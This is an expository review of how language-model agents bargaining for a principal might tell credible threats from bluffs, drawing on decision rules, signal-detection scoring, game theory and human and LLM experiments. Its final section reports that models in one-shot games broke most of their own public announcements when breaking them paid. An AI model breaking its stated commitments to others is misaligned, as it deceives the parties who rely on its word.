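# Whether language-model agents can tell credible threats from bluffs

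## Threats, bluffs and the target's choice

A language-model agent is a language model that makes decisions or takes actions over one or more steps, often with software tools and on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. An agent that buys, sells or settles disputes for its principal will sometimes meet a party that demands something and threatens harm if the agent refuses. Some of these threats are credible, meaning the agent has good reason to think the other side would carry them out after a refusal. Others are bluffs, which the other side cannot or would not carry out. An agent that treats the two alike will either give in to bluffs or resist credible threats and bring on harm greater than the loss from giving in.

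Suppose a food company uses such an agent to buy its packaging. A supplier emails the agent to demand $30,000 on top of the agreed price. If the company refuses, the supplier says, it will fund a campaign telling shoppers that the company's products are unsafe. The campaign would cost the company about $100,000 in lost sales. The supplier is the threatener, and the agent is the target, which must concede or refuse. The email by itself is cheap talk, meaning a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody. Any supplier could have written it, so the agent needs other evidence. It can consider the supplier's capacity, which is whether the supplier has the money and contacts to run a campaign. It can also consider the execution cost, which is what the supplier would lose by going ahead, in advertising fees, legal risk and a customer gone for good. Finally, it can consider the supplier's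 track record, which is how often the supplier has carried out earlier threats after a refusal.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) put 101 cases much like this one to language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In one, a fraudulent firm called ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant, at a stated cost to itself, unless the owner buys a listing in its online directory. The paper introduces the problem with a simpler story, in which Alice tells the AI agent of a businessman named Bob that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100, Bob's business suffers and nobody gains.

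That waste makes bluffing a real possibility. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, reduced the situation to a game in which the victim complies or resists and the threatener accepts or punishes. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so threats start out implausible, and the threatener must make them plausible enough. Schelling (1980), in *Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, made the same point by defining a threat as an assertion that one will do, if the other side refuses, something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes.

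### Pointless threats, warnings and offers

A pointless threat is a threat to do something that would not harm the target even if the threatener did it. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of somebody who vows to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless a rival suspends a campaign. This person may be sincere, whereas a bluffer threatens real harm but will not carry it out. The difference matters for interpreting experiments, because a model that gives in to a pointless threat has failed at the easier task of recognizing that the act is harmless, which comes before judging whether the threat is credible. In preliminary tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models of the GPT-4 generation often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones, and the researchers had to add instructions against it. They guess that this happens because people seldom threaten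 to do something like bake very salty bread unless they have grounds to think the target would mind.

Schelling prefers to call an announcement of painful consequences a "warning" rather than a threat when the speaker has every reason to carry it out. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but if he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat. A packaging supplier that says it will stop deliveries until the company pays its overdue invoices is also giving a warning in this sense. An earlier article, *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), observes that such a speaker only communicates its own incentives, and that both sides are better off if the message works. *On the Immorality of Threatening* (Anderson) instead uses "warning" for a report of a danger that exists whether or not anyone mentions it, as when one person tells another that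 a third is planning to beat him up. People use these words more loosely in ordinary speech, and a target loses little by doing the same, because it can still treat a threat as more credible when the threatener has its own reasons to act.

People who code negotiation transcripts have to draw this line in practice. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of agents negotiating with one another, has a rule for drawing it.

 

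Coders mark language as threatening only when one agent warns of bad consequences to pressure the other into acting a certain way. A neutral explanation that overdrawing leads to annulment does not count, but a vow to take everything, and so get both sides annulled, unless the partner leaves the agent the stone does. Coders do not assess credibility, so they give bluffs and credible threats the same label.

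Offers can be hard to distinguish from threats. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. Both definitions need a baseline for comparison. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished what normally happens from what morally ought to happen, and imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the slave ought to be treated. Nozick used the baseline that the recipient prefers, which makes it a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* raises a problem with letting preferences decide every case. Customers would prefer free electricity, but a utility that cuts off people who do not pay is hardly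 coercing them.

In commerce, the contract usually sets the baseline. A supplier that asks $30,000 for priority delivery is making an offer if the contract leaves the order of deliveries open, and a threat if the contract already guarantees priority. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states the test in terms of payoffs. The victim's surrender must be the extorter's best outcome and must leave the victim worse off than if the extorter had done nothing. Carrying out the threat must also leave the extorter worse off than dropping it. The smear campaign meets these conditions if running it would leave the supplier worse off.

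Whether a threat is a bluff depends on what the threatener would do, and sincerity is a poor guide to that. Anderson points out that a threatener may have no settled intention either way. Schelling describes a house buyer who would pay $20,000 but says he is resolved not to go above $16,000, counting on the seller to give in. If the seller does, neither of them may ever learn what the buyer would have done. Credibility depends instead on the target's evidence, so a bluff can be credible. A target that pays after seeing an excellent forgery, for example, has lost money without reasoning badly. Anderson bases much of his argument on credible bluffs.

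### When conceding pays

The target's choice in a single encounter comes down to a comparison of expected losses. Let H be the harm that the threatener would do, D the cost of meeting the demand, p the probability that the harm follows a refusal, and q the probability that it comes even after a concession. Refusing costs p × H on average. Conceding costs D for certain, plus q × H, since a threatener can take the money and attack anyway. Conceding is therefore cheaper when

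(p − q) × H > D.

For the packaging company, H is $100,000 and D is $30,000. If the supplier would certainly leave the company alone after being paid, q is 0 and the agent should concede when p is above 0.3, the point at which either choice costs $30,000 on average. An agent that puts p at 0.4 thinks the supplier is probably bluffing, but under this rule it should still pay, because the harm is more than three times the demand.

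In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, Myerson (2018) argues that the force of a threat between states is proportional to the probability of punishment after defiance (p) minus the probability of punishment anyway (q). If the agent thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the supplier will run the campaign even after taking the $30,000, the threshold for p rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If p and q are equal, the threat gives the target no reason to comply, however frightening the harm. Myerson adds that powerful states may have more trouble convincing others of their restraint than of their resolve. A company facing a large and vindictive supplier has the same reason to worry about restraint, and an agent that looks only for signs of strength will miss it.

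The formula also distinguishes pointless threats, where H is zero and so no value of p can justify paying, from pure bluffs, where p is zero even though H may be enormous.

In one scenario from Oesterheld and colleagues, an airline tells the operations chief of Miami airport that it will cancel a route unless the airport cuts its landing fees by $30,000. Cancelling would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million, and the airline has a long history of keeping its word in such disputes. Because D divided by H is less than half of one per cent, an agent that follows the rule with q at 0 would concede even if it were 99 per cent sure that the airline was bluffing. Its concession would reveal almost nothing about whether it had weighed the airline's record. Testing whether agents weigh such evidence requires payoffs that put the threshold between the p of the bluff and the p of the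 credible threat.

All this assumes a single encounter with no audience. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that in practice the signal to others can matter too, and a target may have good reason to refuse even credible threats if giving in would invite more of them.

The probability p is the chance that the threatener can carry out its threat multiplied by the chance that it would if it could. Suppose the purchasing agent knows little about the supplier and puts each chance at 0.5. Then p is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is below the threshold. Refusing costs $25,000 on average and conceding costs $30,000, so the agent should refuse. Now suppose the agent learns that the supplier has already booked advertising space, and raises the chance that the supplier can act to 0.9. Then p is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, refusing costs $45,000 on average, and the agent should concede. For simplicity,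 the example treats the booking as evidence only that the supplier can act, though a real booking would also suggest some willingness.

Because the two chances multiply, p can be no higher than the lower of them. If the agent thinks there is only a 0.25 chance that the supplier would go ahead, p cannot exceed 0.25, even if the supplier is certainly able to. An agent that checks only whether the threatener is able to hurt it will therefore give in to many bluffers who could carry out their threats but don't intend to. Execution cost bears mainly on willingness. Track record bears on both ability and willingness, since a threatener that carried out its last threat had both at the time.

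### Scoring an agent

An agent's concession rate is the share of threats of a given kind to which it gives in. Its discrimination is its concession rate for credible threats minus its rate for bluffs. An agent that concedes to 80% of credible threats and 75% of bluffs barely discriminates, with a gap of 5 percentage points, while one that concedes to 60% and 10% has a gap of 50 points. Comparing only their concession rates for credible threats would favor the first agent, even though it also gives in to most bluffs. The comparison is meaningful only if the agents had evidence that could distinguish credible threats from bluffs, which experimental controls need to ensure.

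The raw gap has a weakness at the extremes. Going from 1% to 6% is a sixfold increase, while going from 50% to 55% is hardly noticeable, and both are gaps of 5 points. Students of perception met the same problem when they measured how well people detect faint signals, and they use a statistic called d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"). *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of human perception, has the standard formula:

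d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here a hit is a concession to a credible threat, a false alarm is a concession to a bluff, and z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. d′ measures how far apart credible threats and bluffs lie for the agent, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the agent cannot tell them apart. The agent that concedes to 80% of credible threats and 75% of bluffs has a d′ of about 0.17, and the agent that concedes to 60% of credible threats and 10% of bluffs has a d′ of about 1.5.

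An agent that never concedes can't be bluffed, but its responses don't distinguish credible threats from bluffs. Its concession rate is 0% for both, and because z has no finite value at zero, researchers first apply a small correction, typically adding 0.5 to each count of concessions and 1 to each count of threats. With equal numbers of credible threats and bluffs, d′ is then 0, the same score as for an agent that always concedes.

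Perception researchers report a separate figure for response bias, the general tendency to answer yes or no whatever the stimulus. Tests of threatened agents should report one too. An agent that concedes to 90% of credible threats and 40% of bluffs has the same d′ as one that concedes to 60% and 10%, but it concedes more readily. Which agent serves its principal better depends on how common bluffs are. The table below works this out for 100 threats, using the packaging company's figures. It assumes that threateners carry out every credible threat if the company refuses, never carry out a bluff, and leave the company alone once it has paid.

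| Concedes to credible threats | Concedes to bluffs | d′ | Loss if 20 of 100 threats are credible | Loss if 50 of 100 threats are credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 0.17 | $2.68 million | $3.33 million |
| 60% | 10% | 1.5 | $1.40 million | $3.05 million |
| 90% | 40% | 1.5 | $1.70 million | $2.45 million |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | $2.00 million | $5.00 million |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | $3.00 million | $3.00 million |

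When bluffs are common, flat refusal beats the agent that pays almost everyone. When half the threats are credible, flat refusal is the worst policy in the table. The agent at 60% and 10% then does slightly worse than one that pays every time, despite discriminating far better, because it refuses too many credible threats. So d′ measures whether an agent can tell credible threats from bluffs, but not whether it responds well to them.

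Delegation makes both kinds of error expensive because the principal bears the loss and may not hear of the threat until the agent has answered it. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected that machine agents would often act for particular humans. The principal loses $30,000 for nothing if the agent gives in to a bluff, and $100,000 if it defies a credible threat. A firm may also run the same agent in hundreds of negotiations at once, so a threatener who finds a bluff that works in one can try it in all the others.

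## What should make a threat believable, in theory and among people

The rule for a single encounter requires a value for p, the chance that harm follows a refusal. Game theorists first try to estimate p from the threatener's incentives. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) studies a game that two people play for money. The target moves first and can either share or grab. If the target shares, the target gets $7 and the threatener gets $13. If the target grabs, the threatener can either accept, which gives the target $17 and the threatener $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. Before the target moves, the threatener wants the target to believe that grabbing will be punished.

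### Reasoning back from the last move

Backward induction solves such a game by working out what the last player would do, then using that to work out the move before. After a grab, accepting pays the threatener $3 and punishing pays nothing, so a threatener who cares only about money accepts. A target who foresees this grabs, because grabbing then pays $17 instead of $7. Announcing the punishment beforehand makes no difference, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

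Another pair of plans is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own plan. The threatener plans to punish any grab, and the target, expecting this, shares. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) explains, for a similar game, that a plan to fight costs nothing as long as nobody tests it. But the target would have to believe that the threatener, once faced with a grab, would give up $3 for no benefit. The economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such cases with a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires each plan to be the best available from every point in the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach. The only pair of plans that meets this standard is for the target to grab and the threatener to accept.

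A target who is unsure what the threatener will do can still estimate the probability, p, that the threat will be carried out. Grabbing pays $17 × (1 − p) on average and sharing pays $7, so the threat deters a money-minded target only if p is at least 10/17, or about 59%. This is the packaging company's rule with a harm of $17 and a cost of $10 for meeting the demand.

All this assumes that the players want only money. Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, warns against that assumption, using a television show in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a $100,000 prize. Stealing is the obvious choice for a selfish and greedy contestant, but a fair-minded one may prefer to split. Similarly, a threatener who would give up $3 to leave a grabber with nothing can rationally punish.

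Dufwenberg and colleagues derive such a preference from anger. In their model, a player is frustrated when the best outcome still available is worse than the outcome it expected a moment before, and the gap in dollars measures the frustration. After a grab, the threatener's satisfaction is

own money − θ × frustration × the target's money,

where θ (theta) stands for how prone the threatener is to anger. Suppose the threatener expected the target to share. It was counting on $13 and can now get $3 at most, so its frustration is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 and punishing is worth 0, which makes punishing the better choice whenever θ is above 3/170. A threatener at exactly that level would pay about 18 cents to take a dollar from the target, so it need not have an extreme temper. If the threatener had expected a grab, its frustration would be zero and it would accept, whatever its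 θ.

This is how a costless message can matter. If the target believes a threat, and the threatener knows it, the threatener starts to expect the $13. If the target then grabs, the threatener is surprised and angry enough to carry out the threat. The threat is credible because both of them believe it. By the same logic, a target known to ignore threats could grab safely, because the threatener would not have expected the $13. The argument also requires a threatener who gets angry, which a large supplier's legal department may not do.

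### Capacity

In the deterrence game, the threatener can always punish, and the target knows it. In other settings, the target has to estimate the threatener's ability to punish as well as its willingness, though ability is often easier to prove. Schelling observes that people can prove true things more easily than false ones. A healthy person can call on a reputable doctor, for example, and a firm can open its audited books. Similarly, a supplier that threatens a company with a smear campaign could prove it has the money with a letter from its bank. If the supplier offers no proof when asked, the company has some reason to doubt that it can fund the campaign. This inference is weaker when giving proof would make the threat harder to carry out, as when a hacker can demonstrate access only by revealing which security hole to close.

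Showing that you can carry out a threat doesn't make it more believable when almost anyone could carry it out. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and notes that the man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

### Execution cost and ways around it

A threatener that would lose by carrying out its threat can try to change its own incentives. In Schelling's example, a house buyer wants the seller to believe he will not pay more than $16,000. He could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. The bet makes his claim true, and he only has to show it to the seller.

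The same device works in the deterrence game. Suppose the threatener signs a contract to pay an outsider $5 if it accepts a grab. Accepting would then lose it $2 ($3 − $5), while punishing would still bring zero. Backward induction therefore predicts that the threatener would punish a grab, so the target shares and the threatener collects $13 without paying the $5.

A target can look for weak points in such a commitment. Schelling notes that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, so a commitment is stronger when the outsider is hard to reach. A reputation can replace the bet, but only where other people learn how the dispute ended. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because looking soft would hurt it in the many later accidents it has to settle.

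Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the political use of this idea to the 1950s, when the United States needed credible threats of war to defend interests around the world. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by setting up a penalty, such as anger among voters at home, that they will face only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs by doing something that is expensive whether or not they follow through, such as mobilizing troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

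*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes a costly signal as one that a resolved person sends but an unresolved person is unlikely to send because of its cost. The deterrence game shows how demanding this condition can be. A bluffer, who would accept a grab, ends up with $3 if the target disbelieves the threat and $13 if the target believes it, and so would pay up to $10 for a convincing signal. A threatener who really would punish ends up with nothing if the target disbelieves the threat, and so would pay up to $13. Publicly burning $5 proves nothing, because the bluffer would do it too. Burning $11 is convincing because it leaves the determined threatener with $2 instead of nothing, but would leave the bluffer with $2 instead of $3. This signal uses up $11 of the $13 gained from a believed threat, while the $5 contract costs nothing if it works.

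So a target should consider whether a bluffer would also have found the signal worth buying, not just whether it was expensive. It should also consider how the spending changes the threatener's later incentives. If the packaging supplier has booked nonrefundable advertising space, it has less left to pay to run the campaign, so it is more likely to go ahead, even if it booked the space only for show.

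*Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) summarizes the standard view that cheap talk, meaning costless messages, carries no information when two sides want opposite things, because every threatener has a reason to claim that it will fight. Such messages can help when interests partly coincide, for example when two people need to agree on where to meet.

### Track record

Backward induction implies that a history of carrying out threats should not make later threats more believable, even though such a history seems like good evidence. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one in each town. Each competitor decides in turn whether to enter. If one does, the store can start a price war, which hurts both firms, or share the market. Common sense suggests fighting the first few entrants to deter the rest.

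Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, go through the argument that a chain store cannot deter entrants by fighting earlier ones. In the last town, the store has no later entrants to deter, so it shares the market. Since it will share there whatever happens in the town before, fighting in that earlier town would achieve nothing, and the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town. Even if the store had fought every entrant so far, the next one would still confidently expect it to share. Selten found the conflict between this logic and plausible behavior disturbing, and he thought that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality.

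A little doubt about whether the store gains from fighting is enough to make its threat believable. In Kreps and Wilson's model, entrants believe there is a small chance that the store is strong, meaning that it does gain from fighting. A weak store then has a reason to act strong, because sharing a market even once reveals that it is weak and brings in all the later entrants. In one of their examples, the entrants start with a 10% belief that the store is strong, and each would lose as much from a fight as it would gain from peaceful entry. A weak store would fight for certain as long as more than four towns remained, and entrants would stay out until the last three. Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result from entrants who suspect that the store may repeat its past behavior. As that suspicion shrinks toward zero, fights become vanishingly rare, but the chance that a fight would deter others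 does not shrink toward zero.

A target can work out how far a record should move its beliefs. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a threatener belongs to a committed type that always carries out its threats, and that all other threateners do so 30% of the time. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, use the standard formula, which is an application of Bayes' rule:

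new belief = φ / (φ + r × (1 − φ)).

Here φ (phi) is the current belief that the threatener is committed, and r is the rate at which uncommitted threateners execute their threats. After one execution, the belief is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90), or 27%. Putting 27% back into the formula gives 55% after a second execution. One failure to execute reduces the belief to zero, because a committed threatener always executes.

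To decide, however, the target needs to know how likely this threatener is to carry out the next threat. That likelihood includes the 30% chance that an uncommitted threatener will carry it out.

| Record after refusals | Belief that the threatener is committed | Chance that it executes the next threat | Better choice in the deterrence game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 10% | 37% | Grab |
| One execution | 27% | 49% | Grab |
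| Two executions | 55% | 69% | Share |
| One failure | 0% | 30% | Grab |

The second execution changes the right choice because it raises the chance above 59%. The packaging company's threshold was 30%, so even the 37% chance for a threatener without a record justified paying.

A target learns far more when a threatener fails to carry out a threat than when the threatener carries it out. Even if committed threateners fail one time in 20, a single failure cuts the target's belief that the threatener is committed from 10% to just under 1%.

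Only a refusal produces this kind of evidence. When an entrant stays out, later entrants in Kreps and Wilson's model learn nothing about the store. Similarly, a supplier whose last 50 targets all gave in may never have carried out a threat. Bluffers also may not fight at a fixed 30% rate, because they have more reason to fight when they are building a reputation. In the early towns a weak store fights every time, so r is 1 and the formula does not change the belief. The fight still predicts another fight, but only while there are enough later entrants to impress. A target should therefore ask whether the threatener has future business that depends on its reputation. A supplier about to leave the industry may have no reason to carry out its next threat, even if its record is impressive.

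Outside information can also undermine a reputation. Dilmé and Kolb add public news about the store's true type, which arrives after every round. The news will probably expose a weak store, so the store gains less from posing as strong. In long games, the early entrants no longer all stay out if fighting costs the store more than a certain amount, however patient it is.

### Refusing even credible threats

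A target can have a reputation too. If the packaging supplier is certain to run its campaign unless the company pays, the company should pay in a single encounter. But if other suppliers hear that it did, they may make similar demands. Refusing costs $70,000 more today ($100,000 instead of $30,000), so the company saves money overall if refusing prevents three later demands of $30,000. Schelling describes an everyday version of this defense, in which a bargainer says that if he concedes to one person, he will have to concede to everyone else. He also says it can help to send an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, provided the other side can see this.

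The defense fails if threateners do not know about it before they act. If the company refuses in private, it suffers the full harm and deters nobody else. The threatener may also have already committed itself. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter who each sign a binding final offer before receiving the other's. Their commitments are incompatible, so there is no sale.

Kreps and Wilson analyze a longer version of the same problem, in which a store and a single rival meet repeatedly and neither is sure of the other's payoffs. Both have reputations to protect, and the result resembles a price war. Each keeps fighting, hoping the other will give up first, even when both are almost certain to lose money in the short run.

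A policy of refusal therefore suits a target that faces many threats, can make its refusals public, and can survive the harm when a threatener follows through. It works poorly against rare and ruinous threats. If the campaign would cost the company $10 million, a refusal would have to prevent more than 330 demands of $30,000 to make up for the loss.

Someone who refuses every demand on principle may still know which threats are credible, so experimenters have to ask about beliefs as well as record choices.

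### How people respond to threats

Dufwenberg and colleagues recruited 294 people at Virginia Tech to play 20 rounds with changing partners. In half the sessions, the threatener could send the target a message of up to 140 characters. The researchers varied how much punishing cost the threatener, from $1 to $5. Some rounds used the deterrence game, and others used a longer version in which the target had to grab twice before the threatener could respond. In the longer version, any message came after the first grab.

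People did punish at their own expense, but less often as the price rose. In the deterrence game without messages, threateners punished 65% of grabs when punishing cost them $1, 38% when it cost $3 and 8% when it cost $5. Targets seem to have anticipated this, since they shared in 68%, 35% and 8% of those games. Sharing also fell partly because the same change in payoffs cut the reward for it from $9 to $5. For a target who cared only about money, that raised the chance of punishment needed for deterrence from 53% to 67%.

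Slightly more than half of the messages contained threats. In the deterrence game, targets shared more often after threats (66%) than after other messages (46%). When targets grabbed despite a threat, senders carried it out in 59 of 137 cases (43%), but they punished only 18% of grabs after other messages. A threat was therefore real evidence of what its sender would do, even though it cost nothing to send and more than half of the defied threats were bluffs.

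The players' stated beliefs suggest that targets read too much into the messages. Without messages, targets put the chance of punishment at 41% on average, close to the 38% that threateners planned. With messages, the targets' estimate rose to 60%, but the threateners' planned figure rose only to 45%. Messages also moved money from targets to threateners.

It is less certain that anger explains the punishment. Threats were associated with more punishment even after the researchers controlled for differences between people, but someone who has already decided to punish also has more reason to send a threat. Threateners who had expected the target to share were more likely to punish a grab, as the frustration model predicts, even after the researchers controlled for whether they had sent a threat. This is better evidence for anger, because a threatener who cared only about money would have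 no reason to punish out of disappointment.

Tingley and Walter tested threats in a version of the chain-store game. Each defender faced eight entrants in turn. Each entrant could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers, but knew only that there was a one-third chance that the defender was strong, meaning that it would earn more by fighting. After five repetitions of the whole series, defenders also sent each entrant a message saying that they would fight or that they would not. Only that entrant saw the message, so a broken threat could not damage the defender's reputation. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight, and the threats should have no effect on how anyone plays.

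Threats deterred many of the early entrants. Without messages, 83% of first-round entrants challenged the defender, compared with 38% after a threat. In the second round, a threat lowered the rate from 100% to 52% against a defender whom nobody had yet challenged, and from 26% to 12% against one who had fought the first entrant. From the third round on, threats no longer deterred entry against defenders who had never backed down, and entrants could judge those defenders by their past actions.

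Strong defenders almost never backed down, so a single retreat identified a defender as weak. Entrants mostly understood this and, without messages, challenged such defenders 95% of the time. The rate was 85% after a threat, so even threats from defenders who had already backed down kept some entrants out. These threats were not entirely empty, since defenders who had backed down before chose to fight 17% of the time when they could send threats, compared with less than 3% when they could not.

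The size of these effects is uncertain because everyone played without messages first. Standard theory already predicted that early entrants would stay out, and some may have learned to do so through practice. Dufwenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate groups, and found a smaller effect in a different game, where messages raised sharing from 41% to 58%.

Tingley and Walter suspect that some players never fully understood the game, and that making a threat showed that the sender did understand it. They also mention that people may dislike lying or want to act consistently with what they have said. Their experiment could not tell these explanations apart.

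In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide something of value and the other accepts or rejects. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) defines the game so that a rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who demands a large share is threatening to hurt itself as well. Tingley and Walter describe a 2003 experiment by Croson, Boles and Murnighan in which players were uncertain about what the other would receive if they failed to agree. Costless messages improved a bargainer's results in the short term, but those who lied suffered for it later. A target can therefore punish a bluffer it will deal with again, but not a stranger.

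People also look for signs of willingness to carry out a threat that are hard to fake, unlike an angry sentence in an email. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed, DeScioli and Pinker showed people who were proposing how to split a sum of money a written threat with a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. The threat demanded either half the money or 70% of it. The angry face raised offers when the demand was 70% but not when it was half, because the demand for half was already credible. PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats making them seem more credible*, which puts the number of participants at 870, reports that the researchers think people believe such expressions because they are hard to control.

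Anger also seems to make threats more believable in politics. *Anger Expressions and Coercive Credibility in International Crises* (Yoon, 2025) combined historical statements by leaders with an experiment. Anger led people to see the threatener as more resolved and less sensitive to the losses a conflict would bring, while threats without anger had little credibility and could backfire.

### Past actions or present power

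Scholars of international relations disagree about whether states judge a threat by the threatener's past behavior or by its current power and interests. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press argued from crises of the 1930s and the Cold War that leaders look at an adversary's current power and interests and pay little attention to whether it carried out earlier threats. This approach makes sense because a state that gave up a minor claim may still fight for its capital.

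Other research supports the importance of past actions. Tingley and Walter cite a 2005 study by Anne Sartori of military disputes between 1816 and 1993. She found that a state's diplomacy could change an adversary's mind, but only if the state had already built up its credibility by using force and bearing the losses. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reported in 2015 that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges.

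Experiments suggest that ordinary citizens use both kinds of evidence. According to *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (2026), recent studies found that citizens judge a foreign state's resolve by its capabilities, material stakes, past behavior and costly signals. Leaders in a crisis, who have advisers and intelligence services, may weigh these factors differently.

The historical record cannot easily settle the matter. Tingley and Walter point out that researchers have trouble controlling for what each side already believed. For example, Khrushchev may have had a reputation for toughness before he spoke with Kennedy. Verbal threats also tend to accompany costly signals such as troop movements. States also choose when to threaten, and one with a poor record may threaten only when its military advantage is overwhelming, in which case its threats will succeed and its record will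 seem not to matter.

The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests, because a record shows how a threatener behaved under particular conditions, and the threatener's current power and stakes show whether those conditions still hold. A supplier that has twice spent $5,000 on attacking a customer has shown that it can and will do that much, but it has shown much less about whether it can or will mount a $200,000 campaign. To measure how much weight a target gives to each kind of evidence, an experimenter would have to vary the record while keeping power and stakes fixed, and then do the reverse. Neither of the two deterrence experiments varied capacity, since their threateners could always do what they threatened.

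## Games with payoffs and costless messages

Backward induction can expose a bluff if the target knows the payoffs and the threatener cares only about them. Several researchers have given language models games with stated payoffs that reward this reasoning, but most of the games are about cooperation, not threats.

### Backward induction

A common test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) includes it among 38 games played by 25 models. In the standard version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points in any single round, so the only selfish reason to cooperate is to keep the other player cooperating later. Each model's prompt stated that there would be ten rounds.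 For players who care only about points, backward induction therefore rules out cooperation in every round, starting from the last, just as it rules out price wars in the chain-store game.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost every first round and in 57% of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20% for people. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. These figures combine results from the prisoner's dilemma and other ten-round games of cooperation.

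Gemini 3 Pro shows the clearest sign of reasoning about the end of the game, because it changed its play exactly when punishment became impossible. It did not apply the same reasoning to earlier rounds, but that can be sensible. Against the scripted opponents that copied the other player's last move, the best plan is to cooperate nine times and then defect. GPT-5 Nano comes closest to the theoretical prediction, but it may not have reasoned backward at all, since defecting is the better choice in each round taken alone.

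The Claude result is harder to interpret. The model cited fairness and mutual benefit in its explanations even in the last round, which suggests that it treats cooperation as an end in itself, but Affonso could not rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction to such choices. Either way, the result shows how the model itself acts, while a threatened agent has to predict how someone else will act. A model that would cooperate in the last round may still predict correctly that others would not. Asking each model to predict the other player's last move would measure its predictions separately from its own choices, much as Dufwenberg and colleagues asked their human players for their beliefs.

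The percentages for the strongest models are also rough, because each model played each scripted opponent only once per game. They may not hold for later versions either, since cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a game in which predicting the other side matters more. In each period, two agents each choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The best outcome for an agent is to attack alone, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The prompts gave this ranking but no numerical payoffs. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games per condition.

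When the agents did not know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack. When they knew it would last exactly ten periods, every game did, after an average of 1.7 peaceful periods. Both versions had a ten-period limit, so only the agents' knowledge of it differed. The agents also spelled out the backward argument in their private explanations. A single attacker can end a game, so the 100% figure does not mean that every agent reasoned this way. The results do show that models from three companies can reason backward from a known end, at least when the prompt gives them the ranking of outcomes. A threatened agent usually isn't given this ranking and has to work out for itself what the threatener would gain or lose.

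### Promises that models break

By the same reasoning, a target should ignore an announcement that the speaker will have no reason to honor. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models honor their own announcements. Nine models played six one-shot games in groups of three to five. The prompt told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice, which the others would not see beforehand. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty beyond its effect on the payoffs.

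On average, the models broke 56.6% of their announcements. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest, at 29%, and Gemini 3 Flash the most, at 68%. When a model could gain by breaking its announcement without hurting the group, it broke it 73% of the time, compared with 38% when its gain came at the group's expense.

One of the six games, the public goods game, puts players in a position much like that of someone who would lose by carrying out a threat. Each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. In a group of three, each token contributed returns only half a token to the contributor, so a player always loses by keeping a promise to contribute. GPT-5 broke 83% of its announcements in this game. A model that never contributed, regardless of what it announced, would get the same score, because five of the six possible announcements (zero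 to five tokens) promise a contribution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a little under half, and Qwen3-30B broke none.

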